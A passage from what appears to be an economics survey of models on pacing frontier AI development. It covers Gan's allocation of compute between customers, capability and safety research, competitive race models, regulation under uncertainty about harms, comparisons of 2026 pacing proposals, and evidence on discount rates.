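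The long timescales are a further difficulty. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asked why Aschenbrenner's graphs span hundreds of years when people discussing AI risk usually consider the next 20 to 100. In the newer simulation, the hazard falls by only about 4 percent a decade, even after the planner starts spending on safety. At ordinary growth rates, rising wealth would therefore do little to protect people from a dangerous AI system that arrives in ten years. Growth of 20 percent a year, as in GATE, would make the hazard fall ten times as fast, but AI would have to produce that growth before it became dangerous.

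## Dividing computing power between customers, capability and safety: Gan

The most dangerous stage of AI development may last only a year or two, too short for rising wealth to make people safer. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models such a stage month by month inside a single AI company. A regulator divides the company's computing power, or compute, between serving customers, capability research and safety research. Serving customers stands in for consumption, so this is the published model closest to the full three-way choice.

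### From computing power to risk

The stage, which Gan calls the takeoff period, begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Let x be the share of compute that goes to capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share for customers, so that x + s + i = 1. In the reference case, called "full speed", x is 50 percent, s is 5 percent and i is 45 percent.

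Total compute K doubles every six months, however the company uses it. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period, at a monthly rate of

φ(F) × √(xK).

The factor φ(F) grows tenfold over the takeoff period because better AI systems speed up research. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, and the first half of the capability gain takes about 15 of them. Halving the research share delays the end by only 4.1 months, because the square root means that research speed falls by less than half, and because a slower company has more compute by the time it reaches the later levels.

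Safety knowledge S grows each month by

0.086 × [½ + ½√(s/0.05)].

Half of the learning at full speed needs no dedicated compute, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The monthly hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S),

where speed is the rate at which capability is rising, h(F) is state risk and k(F) is step risk. Each contributes half of the total at full speed. Danger rises with capability, so three-quarters of it falls in the last three months. Safety knowledge shrinks both kinds of risk. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share cuts every later hazard by 64 percent.

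Finally, the value of customer services in month t is

e^(−rt) × √(quality × iK).

Quality rises tenfold over the takeoff period, and the discount rate r is 3 percent a year. Gan assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, for example because an AI that is still under control could help align its successors.

### A cap on lost services instead of a welfare function

The regulator minimises the probability of catastrophe within two limits. Customers may lose services worth at most 11.5 percent of what they would have received during a full-speed takeoff, or about two months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might then overtake the company. In a companion paper, Gan asks when a company can promise to meet both a deadline and a ceiling on monthly risk.

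Gan's regulator takes the size of the sacrifice as fixed and chooses the safest way to use it, so the model cannot determine how large the sacrifice should be. A planner who maximises CRRA welfare chooses the size as well. Gan's model also counts lost services in full at every date, even though a catastrophe might leave no customers to use them.

### Who should give up the compute

Gan's main question is whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Suppose the regulator has already raised the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent by taking compute from customers, which uses up the whole cap. Customers now have 35.2 percent of compute and capability research still has 50 percent. The regulator considers moving one more percentage point into safety.

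Taking the percentage point of computing power from capability research delays later advances in capability and makes the takeoff period end about three days late, while taking it from customers causes no delay.

Those three days lower risk because safety researchers know more by the time each level arrives, but they also raise it because the company spends longer exposed to state risk at each level. At these settings, the extra knowledge has more than five times the effect of the extra exposure, so a point taken from capability research reduces cumulative hazard by 25 percent more than a point taken from customers. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as assumed here, taking compute from capability research would reduce risk less than taking it from customers.

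The delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will release when it is finished. If they can use all of that compute, their share will jump to 95 percent on completion, so they lose a lot from even a short delay. They lose much less if they cannot use more than the 45 percent they had at full speed.

| One percentage point of compute moved to safety | From customers | From capability research, if customers can use all the freed compute | From capability research, if customers can use none of it |
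|---|---|---|---|
| Services lost (share of takeoff-period services) | 1.26% | 2.11% | 1.18% |
| Cut in cumulative hazard | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Hazard cut per 1% of services lost | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.035 |

In the middle case customers should pay, and in the last case capability research should.

The break-even point lies between them. A point taken from capability research cuts 25 percent more hazard, so it is worth taking as long as customers lose less than 1.25 times 1.26 percent, or 1.57 percent, of their services. Waiting for better models accounts for 0.95 percent, which leaves 0.62 percent for the delay in finishing. The delay takes up that 0.62 percent if finishing would raise the value of services by 34 percent. Because value grows with the square root of compute, a 34 percent rise requires 1.8 times as much compute, which would bring the customers' share from 35.2 to 63.5 percent.

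So the compute for extra safety research should come from customers' share if they will receive more than 63.5 percent of compute after completion, and from capability research if they will receive less.

Gan finds that delay matters more if customers need time to absorb the freed compute, because finishing earlier brings forward the whole expansion, including its later and more valuable stages. If the expansion takes two years, finishing is worth a 116 percent rise in services instead of 64 percent, which strengthens the case for taking compute from customers.

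### What moves the threshold

The 63.5 percent threshold is sensitive to several inputs. When it exceeds 95 percent, capability research should give up compute regardless of how much of the freed compute customers can use. When it falls below 45 percent, customers should give up compute even if they can use none of the freed compute.

| Assumption changed | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5% |
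| Capability research uses 65% of compute at full speed | 97.4% |
| Research speed rises with compute to the power 0.3 | 98.2% |
| Research speed is proportional to compute | 41.1% |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of takeoff-period services | 106.5% |

In the two rows after the baseline, cutting capability research causes little delay. When most safety learning needs no compute, adding safety compute achieves little, but slowing down still gives researchers more time. A larger cap raises the threshold because customers have already given up more compute, and each further point hurts them more.

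The length of the takeoff period barely changes the threshold, because customers who fund safety also give up services for longer when the period is longer. The threshold stays between about 60 and 64 percent for periods of 9, 18 and 36 months. The overall level of danger does not change it, because danger scales the benefit of both options equally.

Gan also compares the threshold with one company's accounts. Anthropic's stock market filing implies that at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, and at least 73 percent went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Because 73 percent is above 64 percent, the share beyond which capability research should be slowed whatever happens to the freed compute, Gan concludes that extra safety work should come from slowing that research. However, the 73 percent includes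 free users and some safety work, so the true research share could be below 64 percent. An estimate of the comparable share at OpenAI in 2025 was only about half.

How quickly additional services lose value matters even more. A square root corresponds to CRRA utility with γ = ½, and most planners in the earlier models had γ of 1 or more. In Gan's calculations, the threshold is 43 percent at γ = ¼ and 240 percent at γ = ¾. With log utility (γ = 1), the same formulas give a threshold above 1,000 percent. A planner with those preferences would slow capability research no matter how useful the freed compute was.

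Customers might value AI services differently from consumption as a whole, so the usual estimates of γ may not apply. But the direct evidence that Gan cites also suggests that extra services lose value quickly. When the price of using language models falls by 1 percent, customers buy only a little over 1 percent more. These are short-run estimates, and customers may respond more strongly over time.

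### How far the risk falls

With the 11.5 percent cap, the regulator can lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 51 percent. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent, the regulator can lower it to 14 percent.

| Plan, with all extra safety compute taken from customers | Risk, starting from 75% | Risk, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant safety share of 14.8% | 57.7% | 16.3% |
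| 25.8% for the first 12 months, then 5% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Safety share set separately for 12 stages of capability | 51.0% | 13.8% |

Better timing of safety research lowers the risk by almost 7 percentage points without taking any more compute from customers. Allowing the regulator to cut capability research as well lowers it by at most another 0.9 points. At this cap, the timing of safety research therefore matters more than whether the compute for it comes from customers or from capability research.

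The source of the compute matters more with larger caps. The next table shows the risk under the best 12-stage plans, starting from 75 percent.

| Most that customers may lose (share of takeoff-period services) | Only customers pay | Capability research may also pay; customers can use all the freed compute | Capability research may also pay; customers can use none of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
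| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

Compute grows so fast that even a cap of 69.1 percent reduces the services customers would receive over five years by only about 2 percent. Moving from the smallest cap to the largest reduces those services by less than 2 percent and lowers the risk by 21 to 36 percentage points. The planners who maximised welfare would readily accept that trade, because they would lose everything in an extinction. The last row is the most relevant to them, and there capability research should also get less compute.

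All these figures describe a scenario. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. The 25 percent is a probability that the forecasting team Samotsvety gave for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Gan uses it as a cautious lower value because it does not assume a full-speed takeoff period.

Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. These figures come from an AI Futures Project example in which a system of outside risk assessments and government limits produces the reduction. Gan's assumption is strong, because even at the 5 percent share, safety work halves the hazard every eight months, about ten times as fast as in the main examples of Binder and Bostrom. The best 12-stage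 plan in the first table leaves a 51 percent risk. That risk would be 58 percent if the pause lowered the probability only to 50 percent, and 43 percent if the pause lowered it to 30 percent.

### Why safety comes early here and late in the growth models

In the best 12-stage plan, the company starts with more than a third of its compute on safety and cuts that share to the 5 percent minimum by the time capability is halfway to the endpoint. In the growth models, by contrast, societies spend more on safety as they get richer.

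Gan derives the timing by requiring that the last unit of compute be worth the same in safety as with customers in every month. When customers fund the safety work and its productivity is constant, the ratio s/i changes at the rate

−2λ/A − G + 2r − μ × speed,

where λ is the current hazard, A is all the hazard still to come, G is the growth rate of compute, and μ is the rate at which quality rises with capability. G is 11.6 percent a month and 2r is 0.5 percent, so the ratio falls by at least 10 percent a month unless a limit on one of the shares prevents it.

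The term −2λ/A appears because safety knowledge protects only against future danger. The later the knowledge is gained, the less of the risk it can reduce, from nearly all of it in the first month to almost none in the last. In the growth models the danger has no end date, so the pressure to gain safety knowledge early is much weaker.

The terms for compute and quality come from how customers value services. When γ is ½, a fixed share of compute becomes more valuable to customers as compute and quality grow, so they lose least if it is taken from them early. When γ is above 1, the same share becomes less valuable as services become plentiful, so customers lose less if it is taken later, as in the growth models.

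Gan also assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute and not the amount. Researchers learn as much from a 5 percent share in the first month as in the eighteenth, when that share contains eight times as many computations. This makes early safety research appear to need less compute for the same learning. If the part that needs compute instead improved with the square root of the amount, the effect of growing compute would disappear from the formula. The shrinking hazard and rising quality would still favour using compute for safety early.

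Of these reasons, the assumption that the danger ends is the most persuasive for a period of a year or two, but it would poorly describe the centuries that the growth models cover. So a society could sensibly concentrate safety research at the start of a short AI transition and still spend more on safety in general as it gets richer.

The result would reverse only if the productivity of safety research grew faster than 5.5 percent a month. If productivity rose steadily with capability, it would have to more than triple over the takeoff period. Bostrom's scenarios show that this is conceivable, since safety progress becomes more than twenty times faster once researchers have a finished AGI to study. In Gan's model, however, the danger is over by the time the system is finished, so studying it comes too late to help.

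### When companies compete

The regulator in this model controls one company, sees how it uses every chip and has no rival to respond to. In reality, each company decides how to divide its own computing power.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

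In an account published by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains why, when many firms compete, they keep racing to build AGI even if all of them can expect to lose by it. A firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. For example, suppose AGI carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe whoever builds it, each firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the winner gains 100 if there is none. With two equally matched firms, each can expect 35 − 30 = 5. With four, each can expect 17.5 − 30 = −12.5, and all would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while the others continue can expect −30, so each stays in.

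The number of firms also determines whether extra resources make AGI safer. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are few enough firms that they still expect to gain from AGI, extra resources can lower the risk, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. When there are too many firms, extra resources raise the risk. Limiting access to chips could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain.

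Competition can also make firms hold back. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also delay to learn from their rivals' experiments, and too few may then enter the market. Both outcomes are measured against what would maximise the firms' joint profits, so neither problem depends on harm to the public.

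Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the same takeoff equations to estimate how much competition speeds up frontier AI. Three companies compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three have at stake. Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must lower cumulative hazard to be worthwhile. Under a rule that binds all three companies, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points makes up for receiving the profits a month later. A racing company requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Ignoring the two-thirds of the danger that falls on its rivals adds 0.5 points to the requirement, and fear of losing the prize adds 7.5.

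| Who sets the pace | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing companies | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing companies | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing companies | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no deadline | 69 months | 6% |

The row for three racing companies is an input, because Gan sets the strength of the contest so that they choose this pace. The results are the differences between that row and the others. If the risk is 25 percent at full speed, the common rule without a deadline lowers it to 4 percent.

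The 69-month plan should not be taken literally. It leaves 0.06 percent of compute for capability research, and the companies finish only because their total compute grows almost 3,000-fold in the meantime. Companies that had nearly stopped capability research might not keep buying chips at that rate.

The common rule maximises the companies' joint payoff, so it differs from a social planner's solution, which would also include their customers and everyone else who would die in a catastrophe. Counting those deaths would favour an even slower pace, but a planner would also count the services that customers would miss, which would favour a faster one.

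The two race models give different results for a single cautious company. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company that credibly commits to going slower can lead its rivals to slow down too, possibly to everyone's benefit. In Gan's race, at the baseline settings, rivals do not respond when one company holds back slightly. If one company adopts the common rule's slow pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring.

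Competition also reduces the benefit of the safety spending that Gan's regulator would require. If every company had to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety and kept capability research at 50 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 46 percent. But safer development makes speed less dangerous, so the racing companies raise their research share to 75 percent and the risk falls only to 54 percent. The model exaggerates this response because its companies earn nothing from customers during the race, and so have no reason to reserve compute for them. Still, the result suggests a weakness in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

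## Choosing a pace before danger and safety productivity are known

The planners in the models so far have known how dangerous AI is and how much each year of safety work helps. A real planner would have to choose a pace before knowing either and learn both along the way, perhaps too late to change course.

A planner who considers only the average productivity of safety work will underestimate the risk. Under the earlier plan, which gave 5 percent of output to safety for ten years, AGI arrived with a risk of 0.2 percent. Suppose instead that safety work is equally likely to be a fifth as productive as expected or 1.8 times as productive. Average productivity is unchanged, but the average risk rises to 5.5 percent, almost entirely because the risk is 11 percent in the bad case. A planner who discovers the bad case before launching can spend another ten years on safety and reduce the risk from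 11 percent to 4 percent. The value of going slowly therefore depends partly on what the planner will learn in the extra time.

### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a planner who learns over time whether a new technology is harmful. The technology is more productive than the old one and improves faster, and each sector of the economy can switch to it. If it is harmful, a disaster will eventually reveal this, and some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes the planner think harm is less likely.

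The planner should let a sector switch if the yearly damage after a disaster would be less than L times the new technology's output. When the technology suits all sectors equally well, the formula in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) becomes

L = 1 + (ρ − g_N) × [(1 − R)/(μλη) − R/(ρ − g_O)].

Here g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the new and old technologies, and R is the old technology's productivity as a fraction of the new one's. μ is the probability that the new technology is harmful, λ is the yearly chance that a harmful technology causes its disaster, and η is the chance that a sector then cannot stop using that technology.

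Suppose, for example, that the discount rate is 5 percent and that a new technology is 50 percent more productive than the old one and grows by 3 percent a year, while the old one grows by 1 percent. If μ is 20 percent, λ is 10 percent and η is 50 percent, L is 1.33. Eight years without a disaster lower μ to 10 percent, which raises L to 2 even if nothing else changes. The planner therefore starts with sectors where a failure would do little damage and adds the others as the evidence improves. Acemoglu and Lensman find that the best adoption path is gradual and typically speeds up over time.

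They also find that faster technological growth can be a reason to adopt more slowly. If the new technology grows by 4 percent a year instead of 3, L falls from 1.33 to 1.17. The damage in a stuck sector grows along with the technology's productivity, so faster growth makes the mistake more harmful. This result holds only if damages are large, because faster growth also makes the new technology more attractive.

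### Learning by use

A year without a disaster is weak evidence of safety if few people used the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes that regulators learn about harms from real-world use, and finds that this generally favours faster adoption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory. Gans adds that the case for faster adoption is stronger when society can reverse it.

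A small example shows how much depends on each assumption. Suppose a technology adds 1 unit of welfare a year if it is safe and subtracts 3 if it is harmful. The chance of harm is 30 percent, the discount rate is 2 percent, and a year of use reveals whether the technology is harmful. Never adopting it is worth zero.

| Plan | Welfare if society can withdraw the technology | Welfare if the harm is permanent |
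|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere now | 34.1 | −10 |
| Wait a year and learn the truth, then adopt if safe | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing, then adopt everywhere | 33.4 | −9.8 |
| Try it in 1 percent of the economy for a year, then adopt if safe | 34.3 | 33.9 |

If society can withdraw the technology, waiting to adopt it has almost no benefit, even when society learns about the harm by waiting, and causes a small loss when society learns nothing. If the harm is permanent, adopting the technology everywhere is worse than never adopting it. If the harm is permanent and society can learn about it only by using the technology, the planner's best option is a small trial. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends such trials over a pause, so that society finds the harms while it can still limit the damage.

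A small trial is safe only if the harm it can cause is also small. An AI system capable of killing everyone could do so from a trial in 1 percent of the economy, and no one would survive to use what the trial showed. Gans's argument is therefore much stronger for today's ordinary harms than for extinction.

Safety researchers may need some of both kinds of learning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks that studying them for another year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

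### A speed limit for firms that know more than the regulator

In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a firm decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The firm learns both by use, as the technology grows, and by waiting, as time passes. It may know things the regulator does not. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

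The regulator does not know how the firm learns or exactly what the firm wants, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst case. They find that this is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it were in charge, using only its own information, and forbids the firm to go further. The firm pays no tax below the limit, which changes as the regulator learns more.

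For example, suppose full deployment gives society a gain of 1 if the technology is safe and a loss of 3 if it is harmful. The firm gets the same gain but bears only a third of the loss. Society should deploy if the chance of harm is below 25 percent, but the firm will deploy if it is below 50 percent. The regulator puts the chance at 20 percent and allows deployment, which gives society an expected gain of 0.2.

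If the firm knows nothing more, society gets that 0.2. Suppose instead that the firm has private evidence that the chance of harm is either zero or 60 percent, with zero twice as likely. The firm cancels the project if the chance is 60 percent, and society's expected gain rises to 0.67. If the evidence instead puts the chance at either zero or 40 percent, with equal odds, the firm deploys either way and society still gets 0.2. Society would also cancel on any evidence bad enough to make a risk-loving firm cancel, so the firm's private knowledge can help society but cannot make it worse off than under the regulator's own plan.

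A tax might do better in the last case by discouraging the firm at 40 percent. In the earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo found that a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota also gives the best worst-case outcome if the regulator is unsure only about what the firm will learn. But a regulator who does not know how much the firm would gain might set a tax that stops a worthwhile project.

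Another advantage of the speed limit is that the regulator never has a reason to abandon it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy with the same worst-case guarantee has this property when the technology has a finite number of possible levels. For example, a policy might reward the firm for scaling up as far as the limit allows. The regulator would later do better by removing the reward, because a firm that stops early without it may have seen signs of danger.

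The guarantee starts from the regulator's own estimate of the danger, so a regulator who badly underestimates it will set the limit too high. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be. Their result also holds if society can make the technology safer over time, but computing the limit then requires knowing how quickly safety improves.

### How long it takes to meet a risk ceiling

Nobody knows that rate for AI, yet proposals for regulating AI development depend on it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests limiting the existential risk from each frontier company to, for example, 1 percent a month. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, which limits how long those companies can delay.

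In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks when a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a deadline. As in Gan's model of dividing compute, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk, and it can be delayed by at most 12 months, so development can last up to 30 months. The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies.

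Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model carries a hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling. Safety research has to cut that hazard by a factor of 57, or about 5.8 halvings. If the company puts all its compute into safety, its knowledge grows 2.74 times as fast as with the usual 5 percent share, and each halving takes 2.9 months. Meeting the ceiling therefore takes at least 17.2 months. In general, the minimum number of months is

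ln(h/c)/(0.236a),

where h is the final model's unprotected hazard, c is the ceiling, and 0.236 is the most that safety knowledge can grow in a month at the productivity Gan assumes. The unknown a is true productivity as a fraction of that assumed value. Slowing down or changing the order of the work cannot beat this minimum.

| Safety productivity (a) | Minimum time to meet the ceiling | Strictest ceiling possible within 30 months (hazard per month) |
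|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 months | 0.002 |
| 0.57 | 30 months | 0.049 |
| 0.5 | 34 months | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 69 months | 0.48 |

If safety productivity is below 0.57 times its assumed value, no rule can guarantee limits on both delay and the chance of catastrophe. A regulator who thinks productivity might be only a quarter of the assumed value would have to allow either at least 51 months of delay or a ceiling so loose that the chance of catastrophe could reach 38 percent in a single month.

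These minimums are optimistic because they are calculated as if the company could spend everything on safety for the whole period and still build the final model. To find out what is achievable, Gan looks for a plan that covers both safety work and building the model.

### Safety first, then the normal path

For the first 12 months, the company puts all its compute into safety research and does not advance capability. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then follow the normal 18-month development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the other seven-eighths for safety. Each level of capability arrives exactly a year later than it normally would, which just meets the deadline.

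This plan meets both guarantees if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. The threshold is higher than 0.57 mainly because advancing to a stronger model is itself dangerous. At the normal pace, this step risk doubles the hazard just before the end, so safety knowledge has to halve the hazard once more. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results neither provide a plan that meets both guarantees nor show that none exists.

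At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. Gan compares this with the 75 percent risk at full speed, but that figure was calculated at full productivity. At 0.69, the same equations give a full-speed risk of about 88 percent, so the plan reduces the risk by more than Gan's comparison suggests.

Customers lose 13 percent of the services they would have received over five years, but they receive nothing for the first 30 months. It is also hard to see how a company with no customers would keep doubling its compute every six months, as the second phase of the plan requires.

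Better evidence about safety research would let the regulator keep the promise with a much smaller loss of services. If the regulator can rule out safety productivity below the assumed value, the plan with the smallest loss spends 7.5 months on safety before development resumes. Customers then keep 39 percent of compute during development and lose 4.1 percent of their services over the five years. The risk is again 8 percent.

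The plan also relies on early safety research remaining useful for much stronger models. If half of the knowledge becomes obsolete over the takeoff period, the plan needs a productivity of 1.07 and fails even at the assumed value. This loss alone hardly changes the best time for a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capability compute to safety. Starting immediately is still best or within a fraction of a percentage point of the best. The same is true if safety research instead becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period. Waiting is clearly better only if both changes happen together, and the best pause then starts in month 9 and leaves a 27 percent risk instead of 30 percent.

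In Gan's calculation, even a threefold improvement in safety progress once researchers have a finished AGI to study is not enough by itself to justify waiting. Bostrom's argument for pausing late relied on a far larger improvement.

### Pauses that teach nothing

Suppose safety research turns out to be worthless. If compute stood still, a pause would then only add state risk.

But if compute keeps growing during the pause, the company resumes with more of it. After a 12-month pause at the start, it has four times as much compute as when it stopped and does research twice as fast as it otherwise would have at that point. The takeoff period ends only about 5 months late, because the company gets through the later, more dangerous levels faster. The pause adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard while the company waits and subtracts 0.201 afterwards. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 70 percent,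 even though nobody learns anything during the pause.

A later pause holds the company at a more dangerous level and leaves less progress to speed up afterwards. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause raises the total risk if it starts after month 12.8. A permanent cut in capability research also raises the risk if safety research does nothing to reduce it, because the cut slows progress through the last and most dangerous levels too.

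The benefit of an early pause disappears if fast progress is dangerous in itself. Gan assumes each advance carries the same step risk at any speed. If that risk instead rose in proportion to speed, the early pause would increase the total risk from 75 to about 78 percent. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that chips left unused under an international agreement could produce a very fast takeoff once the agreement breaks down.

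### What this means for the 2026 proposals

The AI Futures Project offers four options for slowing the leading companies. A government could order a temporary pause, during which all compute would serve customers. It could set minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for serving customers and 25 percent for published safety research. It could allow companies to use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Or it could cap each company's monthly risk, as judged by outside assessors.

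Gan compares these options and a variant suggested by Amodei's essay, a pause that moves capability compute to safety research. Each option delays progress by at most 12 months, and the risk at full speed is always 75 percent.

| Rule | Risk at the assumed safety productivity | Risk at half that productivity | Risk if productivity triples over the takeoff period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, all compute to customers | 63% | 67% | 62% |
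| Pause, capability compute to safety | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Minimum compute shares | 16% | 40% | 12% |
| Older models for AI research | 68% | 81% | 56% |
| Cap on monthly risk | 65% | 96% | 10% |

The AI Futures Project considers the monthly cap the best regime if a government can run it well, because it slows companies most near the end, when more capable AIs can help with safety research. The last column supports this argument. But if safety research does not improve so much, the cap is one of the weakest rules in the table, and at half the assumed productivity it is worse than no rule.

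A monthly cap lets the danger accumulate. In Gan's simulation, a company under the cap develops at full speed until it reaches the limit, then stays near it while slowly learning how to go further. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The plan that puts safety first also complies with the cap but spends most of the period far below it. A regulator who wanted a cap would do better to limit the total risk over the whole takeoff period.

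Minimum compute shares and an early pause for safety research lower the risk in all three columns, which is a good reason to prefer them to a monthly cap when nobody knows how productive safety research is. They also don't require the regulator to measure the hazard, though someone still has to check that the safety compute is used for safety.

Amodei's September essay proposes placing outside evaluators in each company, setting common limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordinating globally. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added a proposal for a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. As a first step, Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model for capability research for 14 days after training it.

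*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls a 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models remain once AI is improving itself rapidly. The waiting periods would then total 12 weeks, and the real delay would be shorter because the company could continue its research with older models. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for legislation, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Over six generations, that would total at most 12 to 18 months, close to the year of delay that the AI Futures Project thinks the United States can accept.

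## What is known about the numbers the models need

Gan's ranking of pacing rules depends on how productive safety research is. The other models also need numbers for how much the future counts, how fast extra consumption loses value, how dangerous AI is and how quickly it is improving. Economists have studied some of these for decades, but the best evidence for others is a survey question or a week of one company's records.

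### The discount rate

Estimates of people's impatience depend heavily on the method. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments in which the average adult discounted the future by about 33 percent a year, whereas economists usually set the rate near 5 percent in models of the whole economy. At 33 percent, welfare ten years away counts for 4 percent as much as the same welfare today, compared with 61 percent at the lower rate.

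Neither figure shows how a planner should weigh other people's lives. Governments publish discount rates for public projects, but those rates include more than impatience. The 2022 edition of the British Treasury's *Green Book*, a manual for judging public spending, uses 3.5 percent. Two percentage points allow for people getting richer, one allows for catastrophes and other upheavals that could wipe out a project's benefits, and only the remaining half a point is pure time preference, or impatience for its own sake. A modeller who used the full 3.5 percent for impatience alone would count growth twice, as GATE seems to, and probably some of the extinction risk too.

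Many philosophers and economists favour a rate of pure time preference close to zero, because they think a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives. The economist Frank Ramsey called discounting later welfare "ethically indefensible" in 1928. The Stern Review of climate change (2006) used 0.1 percent a year, and only to allow for the chance that future people will not exist. Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 experts on discounting for a 2018 paper. The most common answer for this rate was zero, the median was 0.5 percent and the average was 1.1 percent.

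The usual objection to a very low rate is that the planner may demand large sacrifices from people today for the sake of much richer descendants. A rate of exactly zero also causes a mathematical problem. Growiec and Prettner note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a future in which humanity never dies out then has infinite value, so the planner ranks it above every future that ends, however good that future is.

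The choice of discount rate greatly affects how much risk the planner accepts. In Jones's model with γ = 2 and ordinary growth, the planner accepts at most a 7.1 percent risk in exchange for unlimited consumption when the effective discount rate is 2 percent. The limit rises to 10 percent at a rate of 5 percent and falls to 0.7 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent.

The effective rate also depends on how the planner treats people not yet born, a question that better data cannot settle. A planner who maximises total welfare subtracts population growth, n, from the discount rate, as Jones does, while one who maximises average welfare subtracts nothing. *The Paradox of Doom* allows for views in between by subtracting θn, where θ is a number from 0 to 1. With 2 percent discounting and 1 percent population growth, the effective rate is 1 percent for total welfare, 2 percent for average welfare and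 1.5 percent when θ is 0.5. A planner who counts only people already alive, as Bostrom does, adds their death rate instead. If 1 percent of them die each year, the effective rate is 3 percent.

### Extinction risk as a reason for impatience

*The Paradox of Doom* examines how people would discount the future if the risk of death were their only reason for impatience. Each year, a person dies of ordinary causes with probability m, and humanity goes extinct with probability M. A selfish person enjoys consumption in year t only if they survive both risks for t years, which has probability (1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t. Their discount rate is therefore about m + M, and they do not care which of the two risks kills them.

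For someone who cares equally about all their descendants, m cancels out when births replace deaths, because somebody in the family is always there to enjoy the consumption, but M remains because births cannot make up for extinction. The same is true in the long run for a planner who adds up everyone's welfare. Growiec and Prettner also consider the "selfish gene" case, in which a child only half replaces a parent, so part of m remains.

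The table assumes a constant population and an ordinary death rate of 1 percent a year.

| Whose welfare counts | Discount rate if M is 0.1% | Discount rate if M is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| A selfish individual's | 1.1% | 2% |
| A genetic lineage's | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| A dynasty's or society's | 0.1% | 1% |

This impatience comes from not knowing when extinction will happen. If everyone knew the date, the individual's discount rate would be m alone, however near the date was. A known date removes the years after it but does not change the relative weight of the years before it.

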